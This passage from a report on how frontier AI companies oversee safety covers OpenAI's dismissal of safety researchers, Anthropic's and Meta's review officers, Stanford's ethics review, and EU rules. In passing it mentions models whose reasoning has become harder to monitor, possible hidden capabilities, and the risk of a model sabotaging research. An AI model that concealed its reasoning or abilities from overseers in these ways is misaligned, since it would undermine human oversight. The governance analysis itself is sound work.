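However powerful these bodies are, they depend on staff who notice problems and feel able to report them. The dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July raised doubts about whether it still had such staff. The Astra system card, published in September, is some reassurance, because the work evidently continued whatever happened to the team. OpenAI had built new biology tests from unpublished laboratory data, surveyed 14 outside experts about where to set the thresholds, and supervised Astra as it spent 29 hours breaking into a web browser. The system card can't show whether the people doing this work still had a manager who would support them in delaying a launch.

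More serious doubts arose on 1 October, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak was also METR's technical contact for the audit and had studied why Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Wang had helped lead the work on safety cases.

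A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They addressed it to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council "because you hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". They warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

The letter does not describe the Mission Advisory Council. The council's inclusion on the list suggests that three well-informed insiders considered it part of the company's safety oversight, but it does not establish who the members are, whether the council has any power over launches, or whether it is a leadership council.

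OpenAI's better-known review body is the Safety and Security Committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. Fortune (2025) reported that regulators in California and Delaware made his oversight a key part of the 2025 agreements that let OpenAI adopt a new business structure. If staff stop raising concerns, the committee those regulators rely on may not learn about problems it needs to know about.

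OpenAI gave a different account of the dismissals, saying at first that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". After the letter appeared, it said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not give specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

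The three disagree about what happened, and their cases are not alike:

- Korbak says the company gave him its reason only in conversation, as Forlini reported: it objected to how he had dealt with METR. His reply was that talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. According to the letter, he discussed this with board members and top executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
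- Wang says that OpenAI's reason was her access to an executive's email. She had been given the access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. She opened a sensitive message by accident, the letter says, and reported it to the executive within minutes.

All three deny leaking information to the press about how hard new models might be to monitor. They have an obvious interest in telling the story this way, and an employer often has good reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal. The main disagreement outsiders can identify is over how clear the rules were. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the letter says that policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time".

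Both sides could be partly right. The researchers might have broken a rule about confidential information, and their colleagues might still conclude that talking to outside safety experts is dangerous for their careers. The colleagues' conclusion is what matters for the review bodies, because employees who don't know what they may share will probably say less than the rules allow, and a Safeguards Report can't include warnings that nobody wrote down.

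In their letter, Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations and not to go ahead with developments that make models harder to monitor. They also asked it to keep Sam Altman's promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Keeping that promise could do more for oversight than adding another internal body. An evaluator with such access might see the group's recommendations as well as the finished system card, and their career would not depend on OpenAI. The company responded publicly to the letter, but the three bodies it was addressed to did not.

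Paul Christiano has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, to which the Safety and Security Committee belongs. According to the foundation, he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center and has tested frontier models for the US government. With this background, he could follow these disputes closely. He could also find the weak points in a report on a model's monitorability without help, which few company directors could do. He will also know many of the people who do this work, which may make it easier for them to reach him when they don't trust the official route.

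## Anthropic and Meta: named officers in place of a council

Anthropic and Meta leave decisions about dangerous models to named officers. At Anthropic, the chief executive decides together with a Responsible Scaling Officer. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and a Director of Alignment and Risk decide. Both companies consult staff from several departments, but neither company's frontier safety framework includes a standing group like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic (2026) lists an Executive Risk Council among its plans from 2024, but only to oversee its security programmes.

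### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic promised to appoint the officer in the first version of its framework, in September 2023. The current version, 3.4, took effect in July 2026. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the officer's duties include

- approving decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the risk assessments,
- reviewing major contracts for consistency with the policy,
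- making sure the policy has enough resources behind it,
- dealing with reports that someone has broken the policy,
- deciding how to interpret it in unclear cases, and
- proposing changes to it.

The duty to review contracts is useful because a launch is much harder to refuse once the company has signed a deal to deploy the model.

The chief executive and the officer together "make the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company does next. If both must agree, the officer has approval power. But the policy has no procedure for resolving disagreements between them, and the Future of Life Institute says the chief executive makes the final determination. He would probably prevail in practice, since the officer is on his staff and the policy has no rule on who appoints or removes the officer.

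Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the post in 2024 from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, according to the website AI Productivity. The chief executive can't easily sideline him because he is a co-founder, and as chief science officer he will understand the tests. But he also has a stake in the research whose risks he is assessing.

### How a Risk Report reaches the board

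The main document for these decisions is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers every model the company has released and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks than earlier reports described. It sets out the test results, the safeguards, the remaining risk, and the company's reasoning on whether the benefits justify that risk.

1. Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and write a draft.
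2. Colleagues comment on it, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders too.
3. The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the officer, who decide.
4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps to choose the directors.

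The internal comments matter most here because they let a researcher who thinks a test is worthless say so in a document the directors will receive, without going behind a manager's back. At OpenAI, no rule guarantees that the directors hear of such an objection. But Anthropic's directors normally get the comments too late to object before the decision is made.

At least 200 employees receive the full report, and all staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions. Before July 2026, everyone with regular clearance was supposed to get the full text. Anthropic restricted access because the company was growing and some of the information was highly sensitive. This is reasonable, but fewer people can now notice if the redacted version omits something important.

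Anthropic can release a model between two Risk Reports, so a Risk Report is not a launch review. If the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, the company publishes a separate analysis. It does the same within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. In the next full report, the company must also consider whether its decisions to deploy models internally still seem reasonable, where no earlier report covered them. For a launch between reports, the main check is the officer's own approval.

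Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes some claims that don't flatter the company. It argues that severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment is "very unlikely" in the models it covers, but that if such misalignment exists, Anthropic's safeguards are at most "somewhat likely" to mitigate the catastrophic harm. It also lists as a limitation that the models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), METR, the nonprofit that audited OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, has questioned the reports' methodology.

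### When the board and the Trust must agree

The trustees hold no equity in Anthropic and are independent of its management and investors, as Anthropic (2026) noted when Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined them in July. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. The trustees can appoint and remove a growing share of Anthropic's directors, eventually a majority. A large enough majority of stockholders can change the arrangement, which limits the Trust's independence.

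The board and the Trust usually only receive the Risk Report. Their explicit approval is required when a decision to go ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk analysis", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little danger given the danger other developers' models create anyway.

Suppose Anthropic has a model that could help a small team make a biological weapon, and the model's safeguards are incomplete. Two competitors already each sell an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic might argue that one more such model would change little. If its decision relied heavily on that argument, the chief executive and the officer could not approve the report on their own. If Anthropic also judged the industry-wide risk to be high, the report would have to cover what it knew about its competitors, how the comparison affected the decision, and what it had done to warn the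 public and encourage regulation.

This argument deserves special suspicion because every developer can make it about the others, and all of them could then release models they consider dangerous. The weak point is the phrase "major role". People who want approval can write a report that relies mainly on the safeguards and mentions competitors in passing. The directors and the employees who read the full text might notice, but they would have to argue about emphasis.

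The requirement matters more because Anthropic has loosened the underlying rule. The company originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't yet make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. One member of the Future of Life Institute's panel thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

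In April 2026 the Trust gained the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationship with anyone there, and they can publish their disagreements. The policy otherwise requires an outside review only when a report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out too much for outsiders to judge the conclusions. The right to request a review is probably the Trust's most useful power over a particular report, because even deep expertise in a field like economics doesn't enable someone to tell from the report alone whether a test for hidden abilities works.

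### Complaints about the officer and the yearly review

When one person both interprets the rules and approves decisions under them, a complaint about a breach may well concern that person. Anthropic therefore lets staff complain, anonymously if they wish, to the officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer's own conduct, at least one board member must receive it. The board gets quarterly updates on all complaints, including those the company could not substantiate, and prompt notice of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. Since February 2026 employees have also been able to ask informally whether something might break the policy.

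About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside organisation to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewers do not assess whether the decisions were right. They could confirm that the chief executive and the officer approved a report after receiving the internal comments, even if both had ignored serious criticism in them.

Procedural checks do find lapses. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed work. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting the lapses, and its argument about rushed tests is plausible. But a company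 can also improve its compliance record by making the rules easier to follow, and a reviewer who checks only procedure has no reason to object to that.

### Meta's two officers

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2026, covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. The Chief AI Officer oversees the whole process of testing and safeguards. The Director of Alignment and Risk, who works under the Chief AI Officer, runs the risk assessments, prepares the published safety reports and is responsible for updating the framework.

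The two officers first assign the model a level of risk, based on tests of a version without safeguards. Staff then add safeguards and assess the remaining risk. The relevant research or product teams review that assessment, along with "a multidisciplinary team of reviewers as needed". Then either the Chief AI Officer or the director can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model.

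Elsewhere, the framework requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for deployment. The two passages differ slightly, but under both the Chief AI Officer can approve a model that the director considers unsafe. The director can raise doubts and ask for more work but has no veto. Anthropic's wording, by contrast, could be read as allowing a veto because it uses "and".

Under its framework, Meta may bring in people from engineering, product management, compliance and privacy, security, legal and policy "as needed" for a risk assessment. A leadership council would have roughly the same people, but the framework gives these reviewers no fixed membership and no formal recommendation to make, and someone can decide that a particular model doesn't need them. An executive can also go ahead despite their doubts without leaving a record of having overridden them.

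Meta also requires a risk review of new launches across the company, and an internal governance team periodically examines how product teams manage risk. The board oversees product and regulatory compliance, but the framework gives it no specific power over model releases.

Meta is still developing a procedure for reporting breaches of the framework. Employees will be able to report anonymously, but every report will ultimately go to the governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the director. A complaint that the Chief AI Officer approved an unsafe model would therefore reach the Chief AI Officer. Anthropic's rule about the board would fix most of this problem with few drawbacks.

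The Chief AI Officer's wider job also creates a conflict. In June 2025, Meta gave the new post to Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data-labelling company Scale AI, as part of an overhaul that put its AI businesses under a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Fortune (2025) described the overhaul as an attempt to win the AI race. A product lead on a council has a similar conflict, but other members can object before the council reaches a view.

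### One officer or a group

The best argument for a single officer is that responsibility is clear, whereas members of a council can each assume that someone else has checked. If Anthropic approves a model that turns out to be dangerous, the directors know which two people to question. An officer can also act quickly, and can't blame a bad decision on the majority.

The drawback of a single officer is that oversight depends heavily on one person's knowledge and independence. On a council drawn from several departments, one member may notice what the others have missed. Six people are also harder to win over than one. A company can replace an officer in what looks like an ordinary reshuffle, whereas several council members resigning on the same day makes news.

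A group is much harder to remove than a single officer only when someone other than the chief executive controls its membership. Google moved 90% of its responsible innovation team to another department, and OpenAI's chief executive can let a council member's term run out. The same protection would work for an officer. If Anthropic needed its board's consent to replace the Responsible Scaling Officer, the officer would be more secure than any member of OpenAI's group.

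A company can also get some of the benefit of a council without having one. Anthropic sends the internal comments to its decision-makers with the Risk Report, which gives them more views to consider and leaves a record when they reject those views. Meta's arrangement provides other views less reliably and does not require a record of their rejection.

### What the officers' decisions show

Anthropic's clearest restricted release was Mythos, a model that found thousands of previously unknown flaws in virtually every major operating system and browser. The Future of Life Institute counts it among the systems that developers judged too consequential to release without robust restrictions. In June 2026, Anthropic released a successor with safeguards, Fable 5, to the public. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it on national security grounds. Anthropic showed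 real restraint by holding back a product as valuable as Mythos, but the institute describes this as the company's decision, so it is weak evidence about the officer.

In another case, in February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold of being able to fully automate entry-level AI research work. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and involved more subjective judgment than it would like. Because of that doubt, it published a report on the danger that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised. This was a sensible way to handle uncertainty, though it did not delay anything. The announcement calls the conclusion "our determination" and does not mention the officer, much as OpenAI wrote "we" about its pauses.

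Anthropic's military work makes it easier to see that a named decision-maker gives outsiders someone to question, though that person may not have the information to answer. The company refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. An interviewer later pressed the chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a strike on a school in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, and maintained that the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

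In November 2026, shortly before its planned stock market listing, Anthropic said it had activated part of its policy, according to a Financial Times report cited in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The listing is likely to increase the pressure on Anthropic's officers, because a decision to delay a model could then move the company's share price the same day.

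Outsiders can learn less from Meta's record. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced Meta's new framework and the safety report for its model Muse Spark on the same day, so outsiders could not read the revised rules before Meta reported on a model under them. Meta has promised that future reports will describe the internal process used to recommend a model for release. If they name the officer who approved the release and summarise any objections, they will be more informative than anything OpenAI has published about its group's recommendations.

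### Dissent and the 2026 grades

The Future of Life Institute's panel, using evidence up to early June 2026, gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, the highest grade among the nine companies it assessed, and gave Meta a D+. Anthropic has the Trust and a legal duty to pursue a public benefit, while Meta is an ordinary for-profit company. Anthropic has also published its whistleblowing policy in full. The institute scored the policies themselves out of ten, and the two companies were closer on those scores than on their grades.

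| Part of the whistleblowing policy | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and who may use them | 8 | 7 |
| Protection against retaliation | 7 | 6 |
| Investigation of reports | 3 | 2 |
| Checks on whether the system works | 0 | 2 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 10 | 8 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 4.7 |

Meta's treatment of people who speak out counted against it. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, wrote a critical memoir, *Careless People*. Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, with a fine of $50,000 for each breach. The US labour board had earlier found some of Meta's broad confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses illegal. A safety researcher at Meta who was thinking of going public would certainly know about her case, although it did not concern the release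 of an AI model.

Anthropic renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024, and its current policy forbids using such clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns. The institute found no publicly reported case of retaliation at Anthropic, but employees may still disagree with the officer's decisions.

Both companies scored zero on whether they have a separate channel for complaints about senior executives. Anthropic requires complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to go to a director, but it has no equivalent rule for the chief executive, the other person who makes the final decision.

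## What studies of internal review have measured

Most evidence about review bodies at AI companies comes from the companies or from people who have fallen out with them. Outside researchers rarely observe these bodies at work. The closest thing to a measurement comes from Stanford University, where a panel reviewed AI projects before the researchers received funding, and evaluators then asked the researchers what had changed.

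### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

American universities have Institutional Review Boards, which protect the people who take part in experiments. Under federal rules, these boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, so many AI projects need no ethical review. Stanford academics set up the Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to fill this gap. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the program's first year.

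The panel had no legal authority over research, but the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which funds AI projects, had agreed not to release any grant until the researchers completed the review.

1. Researchers attach a short statement to their grant proposal. They describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and the design decisions they are making to reduce those risks.
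2. HAI judges the scientific merit as usual and passes on only the proposals it wants to fund.
3. At least two panel members read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and privately score their concern from 1 to 5.
4. The panel meets to discuss the proposals with the highest scores. It clears some proposals at once and sends others back with questions.
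5. Those researchers reply in writing or talk to one of the panel's chairs. If the two sides can't agree on a plan, the panel can recommend against funding.

The exchange takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*. HAI made the final decision on each grant, so the panel was only advisory. But HAI had agreed to wait for the panel's advice, whereas OpenAI's chief executive can decide without the Safety Advisory Group if the group takes too long.

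In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It sent back all six large proposals and ten of the small ones, three of them more than once, but eventually supported all 41.

One of the large projects was developing AI tutors for schools. The panel asked whether schools might use them to replace teachers, and whether a tutor rewarded for keeping students engaged would neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers agreed to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present, and to consult experts on educational equity.

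Another team was working on sensors that detect stress at work, which an employer could use to spy on staff. That exchange ended with a promise to explain the privacy protections in every paper from the project. This is a much weaker safeguard, because an employer who buys a similar product can ignore the papers.

The panel's members raised a new risk in 26 of the 35 small projects but suggested specific ways to reduce a risk in only six. One medical researcher complained that the panel had not helped to decide whether the benefits outweighed the harms. A company's leadership council has to make that judgment before every difficult launch.

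### How much the review changed

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the researchers with small grants and got answers from 23 of the 35 projects. Of those who answered, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, as did 67% of those whose proposals the panel had sent back. The sample is small, and Stanford gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the overall result.

Every respondent was willing to go through Stanford's ethics and society review again. Michael Bernstein, one of the review's founders, said in Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts* that he had expected complaints about red tape. But 37% of those whose proposals had passed without further questions said they would return only if they had to, so a voluntary review would probably have lost many of them.

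The follow-up interviews are less encouraging than the survey. Only four of the 16 researchers could name a concrete change they had made, and for two of them the change was significant. One engineering team was reconsidering its main research question to put privacy first. Six more researchers were at an early stage and expected the review to affect their work later. Five reported no change. The last said the review could have made a difference, but the panel's concerns were about data the team had already collected.

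The gap between 58% and four people out of 16 is a good reason to be cautious about self-reported effects. A researcher can honestly say that a review influenced a project when it mainly made them think harder. They may also want to be polite about a panel they will face at their next grant application. Bernstein and colleagues had no record of how the researchers approached ethics beforehand, and a few researchers had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. But the survey left out the six large grants, where the panel had asked for the most, so it may have missed some of the biggest changes.

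The study also does not show whether researchers kept their promises, although the panel planned to look at each project again in its annual grant report. Among respondents, 73% thought the review made public criticism of their project less likely. That benefits the researchers, but it is also what critics of ethics washing would expect them to value.

Stanford HAI (2024) told the US National Science Foundation that by November 2024 the programme had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, worth more than $67 million. The programme's staff now record the risks in every project. Bias came up as a risk in 80% of projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. Staff have also given researchers a fuller template with examples, which many had asked for in the first year. But the staff reported no new figure for how many projects changed, so the best estimate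 still comes from the 2021 survey.

In one reported case, a team wanted to build an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals are toxic, and realised while filling in the review template that someone could use it to design poisons. The panel pressed for stronger safeguards than the team had proposed. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry and other scientists, concluded that existing guidance was inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the panel for more help. The panel then began developing a framework for handling misuse of AI in biomedicine. The Stanford Daily reports that other researchers have also asked for reviews that no grant required.

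### What a company could copy

Timing is the easiest feature to copy. The example of the researcher who had already collected the data shows how quickly a project becomes hard to change.

Control over funding is harder to copy but probably matters more. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could tie review to other resources, such as permission to hire staff or interns. At a developer of frontier models, computing time would be an even stronger incentive. If large training runs could not start until the council had reviewed the plans, research teams would have a reason to answer its questions promptly.

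Panel members wrote their first comments anonymously, and the chairs handled any further discussion, to avoid damaging relations between colleagues. A company could also adopt this practice, which would help even more on a council whose members may soon need a favour from the team they are reviewing.

The Stanford model would face two obstacles in a company. The first is that the executives who control the budget usually want the product, so they would have to keep accepting delays that are against their interests, whereas the funder at Stanford lost little if a project started late. The second is scale. David Magnus, another of the founders, said that reviewing 400 or 4,000 proposals was very different from reviewing 35 or 40. Microsoft already does thousands of launch reviews, but a frontier developer starts far fewer large training runs, and the Stanford model would suit those better.

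However, early review can't replace a launch review. A professor can often foresee who might misuse a stress sensor, but a frontier model's most dangerous abilities may appear only when staff test it.

### What people inside companies describe

In the most recent interview study, *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024), Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan spoke to 25 industry researchers, whose work can pass quickly into products. They found that four things shaped whether these researchers dealt with possible harms: their relationship with product teams, a culture that put innovation and speed first, misconceptions about what societal impact means, and a lack of support for assessing it.

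Deng and colleagues then designed an impact assessment form with these researchers and 16 experts, and tested it on 15 interns at a large American technology company. Interns have little power to delay or redirect a project, so the trial can't show how senior researchers would respond to an awkward answer.

Three older studies focus on employees whose job, official or not, is to get colleagues to take ethics seriously: *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019), *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020), and *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023).

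| Study | Interviews | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | 17, plus fieldwork | People working on ethics at companies with over 1,000 employees and a base in California |
| Rakova and colleagues | 26, at 19 organisations | Staff in product, engineering, legal, policy and other jobs, but not pure researchers |
| Ali and colleagues | 25, plus about 40 hours at talks and events | Mainly current and former AI ethics staff at technology companies |

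Product teams were often in a hurry but seldom hostile. One former employee told Ali and colleagues that teams would say, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Ethics staff often saw a product only after its model had been trained, when a serious objection meant rushed work before the deadline. Their experiences were better when teams consulted them at the idea stage, which fits the Stanford results.

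Metrics made the problem worse because companies judged staff on revenue, users or clicks. Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed said that no available measure captured what their own work achieved. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than restraining it, and he never saw evidence that strong.

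In that company, the person raising the concern bore the burden of proof. A council can reverse this by requiring the product team to show that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI does something similar when it treats a model as having crossed a threshold because it cannot rule out that the model has.

Companies also reorganised frequently. The same intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out what earlier projects had already tried. Ethics staff had little formal authority, so they worked mainly by persuasion and relied on relationships that each reshuffle broke up. One staff member looked for the most influential person on each team before presenting results. Another almost never said "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help make "a better product".

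This can work, but it makes the result depend on who knows whom. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company, which is surprising even though ten acquaintances are not a proper sample.

This work was hard on the people who did it. Eleven of the 26 people in the study by Rakova and colleagues did it on top of their official jobs, and volunteers had trouble getting credit for it in performance reviews. One man told Ali and colleagues that he had left a company where he had started the AI ethics work. He feared discovering a serious problem just before a launch and having to become a whistleblower without protection. Interviewees thought the risk was greater for colleagues from marginalised backgrounds, and many mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google.

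Most of these people worked without a strong review body, so their accounts mainly show what happens without one. A small minority in the study by Ali and colleagues described a compulsory assessment early in development, after which a committee had to approve any "sensitive use". They usually liked this process, and one described it as "checks and balances". Microsoft also uses the term "sensitive use", but Ali and colleagues do not name the companies.

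Rakova and colleagues also ran a conference workshop with 13 small groups. Several groups proposed that people at many levels, from individual employees to committees and directors, should be able to stop an AI system without being overruled. The participants had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI, so the proposal reflects what committed practitioners want. The workshop did not test whether such a veto would work, and a company in which dozens of people could each stop a product might release very little.

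### What interviews cannot show

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. People with the worst experiences may have been the least free to talk, but satisfied employees may have seen no reason to reply, so it is hard to say which way this distorts the findings. Rakova and colleagues recruited people through recommendations from other participants, which tends to produce a sample of people who know and agree with one another.

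Interviews are a good way to learn how a concern gets lost, but a poor way to measure how often that happens. Ali and colleagues cite a survey of people who audit algorithms, 80% of whom had made recommendations that nobody implemented. That figure counts auditors who had this experience at least once, so it doesn't show what share of recommendations companies ignore.

Success is also harder to see than failure because, as Metcalf and colleagues note, companies rarely talk about products they chose not to launch. They argue that companies therefore copy one another's reactions to public scandals and learn little from decisions that quietly went well.

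The three older studies also deal mainly with fairness and similar harms, and their interviews took place before most developers had frontier safety frameworks. Pressure to launch has not gone away since. Metrics may be less of a problem for catastrophic risks, because testing whether a model helps a beginner make a pathogen gives a clearer result than asking what is fair, though reviewers still have to decide whether to trust the test.

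### Advice on designing a council

Researchers have written more about how to design a review body than about how existing ones perform. Schuett and colleagues divide the design of an ethics board into five choices and judge each option by how it would affect the board's ability to reduce risk. They base their advice on reasoning and do not test it, but the other studies give some support for particular options.

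- **What is the board responsible for?** Both the Stanford results and the interviews favour reviewing research plans as well as launches.
- **What is its legal structure?** A company can set up the board internally, which favours access, or as a separate organisation, which favours independence.
- **Who sits on it?** Stanford's pairing of a reviewer from a related field with one from elsewhere is cheap to imitate. A company could require at least one reviewer with no stake in the product.
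- **How does it decide, and is the decision binding?** The workshop groups wanted a veto that nobody could overrule, but Schuett and colleagues doubt that a company can give an internal body one that the law would enforce. Stanford's compromise, in which the funder must wait for advice that it may then reject, is easier to achieve.
- **What resources does it have?** A board without its own staff has to rely on what the project team chooses to show it.

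Internal audit has a different purpose, which is to tell directors whether any of these arrangements work. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) starts from the Three Lines Model, a standard way of dividing responsibility for risk within a company. The first line is the teams that build and run the product, who manage its risks from day to day. The second line is risk and compliance specialists, who advise and challenge those teams. The third line is internal auditors, who check whether the whole system is adequate and effective and report their assessment to the board of directors.

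An auditor would therefore examine how the council works rather than decide again whether a model is safe. They might pick ten launches and check whether each one reached the council in time, whether the council saw the unfavourable test results, and what happened to its recommendations. Schuett thinks frontier developers need this kind of audit because dangerous abilities can emerge unnoticed, and because a company may be unable to prevent harm once it has deployed a model. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed got no credit for such audits.

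He also acknowledges that audits add friction, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefit depends on whether the people involved can recognise a bad practice. The last of these is a serious problem in AI, because an auditor who can follow a dispute about a model's hidden abilities could probably earn more by building models. Capture is a familiar worry too, because a chief executive can weaken auditors in much the same way as a council, by choosing who serves.

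*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considers what auditors can check beyond tests of individual models, how much technical information they need, whether they should be employees or outsiders, and how often they should report. Outsiders are more independent, but every extra person with access to a model's secrets makes a leak more likely. An annual audit may describe models that the company has already replaced, while constant audits would take up the time of the people doing the safety work.

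### The missing comparison

No known study compares a company's decisions with and without a leadership council. The Stanford survey was done at a university and had no comparison group, and the interviews describe obstacles but don't follow particular products to a decision. It is therefore unknown whether a council leads a company to delay more dangerous launches or only to document them better.

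A company that reviews many cases could measure part of the effect of internal review with an experiment. Microsoft's sensitive uses team, for example, could randomly assign borderline cases to either the full panel of specialists or the ordinary process, then compare the safeguards, delays and later incidents. The most dangerous cases would all still get the full review. Frontier developers release too few major models for such an experiment, but they could have each council member record a judgment before the discussion. Comparing those judgments with the company's original launch plan and its final decision would show how often the council changed anything, and whether it added caution or removed it.

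## What the law requires of internal oversight

None of the main laws on frontier AI requires a company to have a leadership council. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois ask developers to decide who is responsible for severe risks and, in most cases, to publish a description of the arrangement. The strongest legal protection for an internal review body applies only to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. In 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware included the committee's powers among the conditions for the company's restructuring.

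| Rule | What it asks for inside the company | Status in December 2026 | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Four separate roles, enough resources and a healthy risk culture | Voluntary, but tied to duties that the EU has been able to enforce since August 2026 | European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | A published account of governance practices, and an anonymous reporting channel | In force since January 2026 | State attorney general |
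| New York's RAISE Act | A published safety framework | Starts 1 January 2027 | A new state office and the attorney general |
| Illinois SB 315 | Whistleblower rules, then a framework and a yearly outside audit | Starts 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit from 2028 | State attorney general |

### Four roles in the European code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can meet these duties by following the code or by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not demand information, get access to models or order a recall until a year later. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

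Measure 8.1 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) divides responsibility for severe risks among four roles. These roles resemble the Three Lines Model that Schuett applied to AI developers, with the directors added at the top.

| Role | Who would normally hold it | Could a leadership council hold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of how the company manages risk | A committee of directors or another independent body | No, because its members work for the executives |
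| Ownership of the risks | The executives who run research and product | Not as a body, though some of its members will |
| Support and monitoring, including risk assessments | An executive who does not run research or product | Yes, if someone with no stake in the launch leads it |
| Assurance that the process is adequate | Internal auditors, with outside auditors where appropriate | No, because it would be checking its own work |

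A council that reads test results and challenges the people who want to launch fits the third role best. But the code's model arrangement gives that role to an executive who isn't responsible for the work that creates the risk, and a typical council includes the heads of research and product, who are. A company could draw on their knowledge and avoid most of the conflict of interest by having a chief risk officer run the council and letting them advise without voting.

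G42's committee of risk specialists and a lawyer fits the third role, monitoring, more easily than most councils would. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, fits it less well because he is also the chief science officer. To follow the model arrangement, Anthropic would have to give the monitoring role to someone else.

The code mentions councils as examples of an independent body that could take on oversight. Reading this as permission for a company to use its own council would be hard to justify, since people whose careers depend on the chief executive are hardly independent.

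None of the four roles includes a veto. In OpenAI's process, an internal group advises, the chief executive decides and a board committee oversees. This process could probably satisfy Measure 8.1 without any change to the override.

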